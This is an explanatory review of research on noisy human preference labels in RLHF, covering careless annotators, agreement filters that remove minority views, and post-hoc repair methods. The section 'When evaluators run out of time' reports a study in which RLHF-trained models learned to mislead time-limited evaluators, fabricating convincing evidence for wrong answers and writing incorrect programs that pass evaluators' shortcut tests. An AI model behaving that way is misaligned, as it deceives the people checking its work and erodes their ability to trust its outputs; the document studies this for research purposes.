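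These results suggest that moderate random carelessness is tolerable. If careful people always gave the right answer, only 10 percent of labels would be wrong at η = 0.8, and 30 percent at η = 0.4. But careful people also make mistakes, and Gao and colleagues cite an estimate that 19 to 37 percent of crowdworkers' preferences are wrong, so some projects may be able to tolerate little more carelessness.

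The researchers concluded that the amount of noise mattered but its type did not. However, they tested only labels flipped at random, labels flipped more often on close calls, and labels based on scores with random errors. None of these types of noise consistently favoured long or confident replies.

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested patterned errors using simulated robots. A program compared clips of the robots' movements and made mistakes that depended on features of the clips, such as how similar they were. A leading method for filtering out bad labels did much worse with some of these patterns than with random errors, and methods without any filtering outperformed it in most settings.

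Robot movements are very different from chat, and in a walking task one of the patterns was easier to handle than random noise. Still, the likely reason for the failures also applies to preference labels. A random error stands out because it doesn't fit what the model has learned from other labels, whereas a patterned error resembles a pattern the model should learn.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the noise in real datasets at 3.6 percent for NVIDIA's HelpSteer, 39 percent for Anthropic's early dataset and 48 percent for a dataset called SHP. But a low estimate doesn't guarantee a good reward model. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) cites tests on difficult chat comparisons where guessing would score 50 percent. Reward models trained on HelpSteer, OpenAssistant or Anthropic's data scored no more than 60 percent,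 while one trained on the newer HelpSteer2 scored above 80.

Wang and colleagues use these 2024 results to argue that noisy data limits reward models' performance. Noise is probably part of the explanation, but HelpSteer did badly despite its low estimated noise, so the choice of prompts and replies may also matter.

### When evaluators run out of time

A language model can also learn to exploit the shortcuts its judges take. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid people to judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. Thirty-five Upwork workers judged answers to questions about passages of text. They had three minutes per answer, and earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, so hardly anyone could have read one in full. Ten students judged computer programs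 and had ten minutes for each.

| Task | What the model learned to satisfy | Wrong answers people accepted, before | Wrong answers people accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reward model based on judgements made without a time limit | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | The two simplest tests for each program | 29.6% | 47.9% |

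The trained models were hardly more accurate than before, but they were more persuasive. On the reading task, they supported wrong answers by inventing more convincing evidence and making more consistent arguments.

The programming result shows most clearly how training can teach a model to satisfy an evaluator's shortcut. In a pilot study, evaluators checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers imitated human approval by rewarding the model for passing two simple tests. The trained model produced incorrect programs that passed all three to five tests evaluators wrote for them. Its programs were also harder to read, which made evaluators more dependent on their tests.

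The evaluators made an effort, using the full three minutes on the reading task and spending slightly longer on programs written after training than on those written before it (558 seconds against 540). They were still misled, despite a bonus for correct verdicts.

The effect of the time limit is less clear, because every group had one. The reward model based on untimed judgements led to about as large an increase as the one based on casual votes, so giving annotators more time may not be enough. But the people who were misled had a time limit, and might have caught more errors without it.

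*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied the time available and found that people with enough time were better at evaluating information. But among them, those who could use a chatbot throughout scored 34.0 percent at judging trustworthiness, compared with 44.3 percent for those without one. This is indirect evidence about annotators, since the participants weren't labelling preferences.

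The programming bonuses may also have distorted how confident evaluators said they were. Evaluators who claimed to be certain earned $9 if their verdict was correct and $1 if it was wrong. Those who claimed to be 75 percent sure earned $4 or $2, and those who said they were completely unsure earned $2. Someone who was really 60 percent sure would therefore earn $5.80 on average by claiming certainty and $3.20 by claiming 75 percent. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn against treating the ratings as true probabilities. A reward model trained on such ratings could learn the effect of the pay rule as if it were strength of preference.

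Confident writing can also mislead evaluators. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that annotators preferred more assertive replies and that assertiveness distorted their judgement of errors. The study found preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models disproportionately assertive.

### Whom a filter removes

Many projects try to remove careless work by dropping annotators who often disagree with the rest, but this can also remove careful people with unusual tastes. Suppose annotators judge 20 pairs of replies. In 10 pairs, one reply contains an error. In the other 10, the replies differ only in tone, and most people prefer the gentler one. The table shows how often four annotators might match the majority.

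| Annotator | Error pairs | Tone pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, prefers gentle replies | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 18 of 20 |
| Careful, prefers blunt replies | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| Guesses | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| Always picks the longer reply | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 14 of 20 |

A filter that requires 12 matches removes both the annotator who likes blunt replies and the one who guesses, but keeps the one who looks only at length. Golden questions about the errors would show that the annotator who likes blunt replies was careful, which the total number of matches doesn't show.

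The mistake affects the scores too. Suppose that seven of ten annotators prefer the gentle reply, two prefer the blunt one and one guesses. The gentle reply wins 75 percent of the time, which implies a score gap of 1.10. Removing only the guesser raises the gap to 1.25. Removing all three makes the gentle reply win every time. No finite gap fits that result, so training keeps widening the gap until something else stops it.

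*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski et al., 2025) tested three common filters on two datasets in which earlier quality checks had identified spammers. In one, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. The other was a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them spammers.

On the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than keeping everyone. On the safety ratings, two of the three filters helped, but only when they removed a small share of people. Once the filters removed more than about 5 percent of annotators, the average labels moved further from those of the genuine annotators. Five percent of 123 people is about six, so removing that many would leave at least 13 of the 19 spammers.

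The filters failed partly because they work best on people who answer at random. Most of the real spammers gave answers as varied as everyone else's, and those who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. The earlier checks may have misidentified some people, and two datasets are too few to set a general limit of 5 percent. But the results suggest that developers shouldn't filter by agreement alone when they want to preserve differences of opinion.

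Filtering can also make a dataset look more reliable than it is. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge most pairs and kept the three most similar judgements. They dropped the 10 percent of pairs where even those three differed widely, then the 22 percent where the average was close to neutral. Agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.878, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

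Some increase in agreement was inevitable because the procedure removed disagreement. Three people flipping coins would all agree on a quarter of pairs, and a dataset containing only those pairs would show perfect agreement. A reward model trained on the filtered data topped a public leaderboard in October 2024, so the filtering was compatible with good results. But the leaderboard test has one correct answer per pair, so it can't show whether minority preferences are missing.

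Filtering by consistency also has risks. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores each person gave to similar requests. In a dataset of harmfulness ratings, the more consistent half of people gave ratings 13 points higher on a 100-point scale than the others. Removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of requests.

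The researchers conclude that inconsistency leans towards leniency and is not just random noise. Another possibility is that people who rate almost everything near 100 have little room to contradict themselves, so the filter would partly select for harsh raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

### Repairs after collection

A developer can correct for random errors without identifying them. At η = 0.8, guessing reverses 10 percent of careful choices, so subtracting 0.1 from the observed share and dividing by 0.8 recovers the original share. For example, an observed 82 percent becomes 90 percent. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan) builds tolerance of random flips into the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, and proves that the method works.

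The same correction makes patterned errors worse. If careless annotators always choose the longer reply, a true tie can appear as 60 to 40. The correction turns this into 62.5 to 37.5, which strengthens the false preference for length.

Another approach estimates how reliable each annotator is. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) use the annotators' estimated reliability to infer the true preference for each pair, use those preferences to update the reliability estimates, and repeat until both settle. Training then gives less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagree. With five equally reliable annotators, a pair with a 3–2 vote gets a little under 60 percent of the weight of a pair with a unanimous vote.

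The researchers tested this on MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, and on HelpSteer2. The table shows the win rates of DPO-trained models on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

| Model and dataset | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | DPO with reliability estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MultiPref | 36.9% | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MultiPref | 74.4% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
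| Llama 3 8B, HelpSteer2 | 36.9% | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HelpSteer2 | 74.4% | 74.8% | 76.9% |

The method helped in three of the four cases, though in one of them it only brought the model back to roughly where it had started. About half of the gain for Llama on MultiPref came from dropping the choices that annotators had been least sure about, which alone raised the score to 45.2 percent. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers had to group labels by their position in the list. The improvement there may therefore have little to do with individual reliability.

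Huang and colleagues assume that each pair has one true preference, which is a problem for annotators with minority preferences. In the example above, the careful person who likes blunt replies would look about as unreliable as the guesser. Someone who disagrees with the majority on nearly every pair would be treated even worse, because the formula would count their vote for one reply as evidence for the other. *RE-PO*, which names low-effort feedback as one source of noise, likewise weights each label by how likely it is to be correct.

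*NUTMEG* (2025) avoids some of this by estimating separate answers for different groups of annotators. In simulations, it could distinguish spam from genuine disagreement between groups, but it had trouble when too few members of a minority group had judged an item.

Developers can also remove pairs with suspect labels or reverse the labels. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning data on four datasets. Removing a pair whenever most of six public reward models disagreed with its label gave the best average score on all four. Reversing those labels gave worse results than no cleaning on three. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the average score was 6.3 without cleaning, 8.5 after removal and 3.2 after reversal. If the reward models are wrong about a label, removing the pair loses a good example, but reversing the label turns it into a bad one.

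The comparison is partly circular, as it is with golden questions chosen by a reward model. Another reward model produced the average scores, so a bias towards length shared by both models could raise them even if people liked the replies no better.

A small set of trusted labels would be a more independent check. *CleanRM* (2026) proposes learning from many noisy labels and a few clean ones, because some items are labelled much less reliably than others. Trusted labels could also reveal a consistent bias in the ordinary ones. If trusted annotators were evenly split on pairs where ordinary annotators favoured the longer reply 60 to 40, the developer could subtract 0.41, the log-odds of that 60 to 40 split, from the longer reply's score.

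### What repairs cannot recover

Mistakes that most annotators share are very hard to correct. In the study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators accepted 70.2 percent of a model's wrong answers after it had been trained on Arena votes. If three such evaluators judged each answer independently, a majority would accept 79 percent of the wrong ones. A method that estimates annotators' reliability from their agreement would then tend to treat the mistake as correct and give less weight to anyone who caught it.

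Repairs also can't recover a preference that an annotator never had. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a PRISM participant who scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They examined 44 cases in which someone had given identical exchanges clearly different scores, and judged that in 25 of them the person had no real preference. The sample is small and the cases were chosen for their inconsistency, but annotators usually have to give an answer whether or not they have a preference. Wang and colleagues offered no "equally good" option, to make people look harder for differences. This may encourage care on close calls, but it also makes annotators choose even when they prefer neither response.

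Finally, every repair relies on existing labels, so it cannot recover preferences that nobody expressed. FLIGHTPREF's customers seldom mentioned their weaker preferences, and LIGHT's players avoided dry subjects. Suppose that a fifth of a chatbot's users prefer blunt replies but none of its annotators do. The annotators will agree with one another and repeat their choices consistently, so the data will look reliable. The developer would have to recruit some of those users to learn what they prefer.
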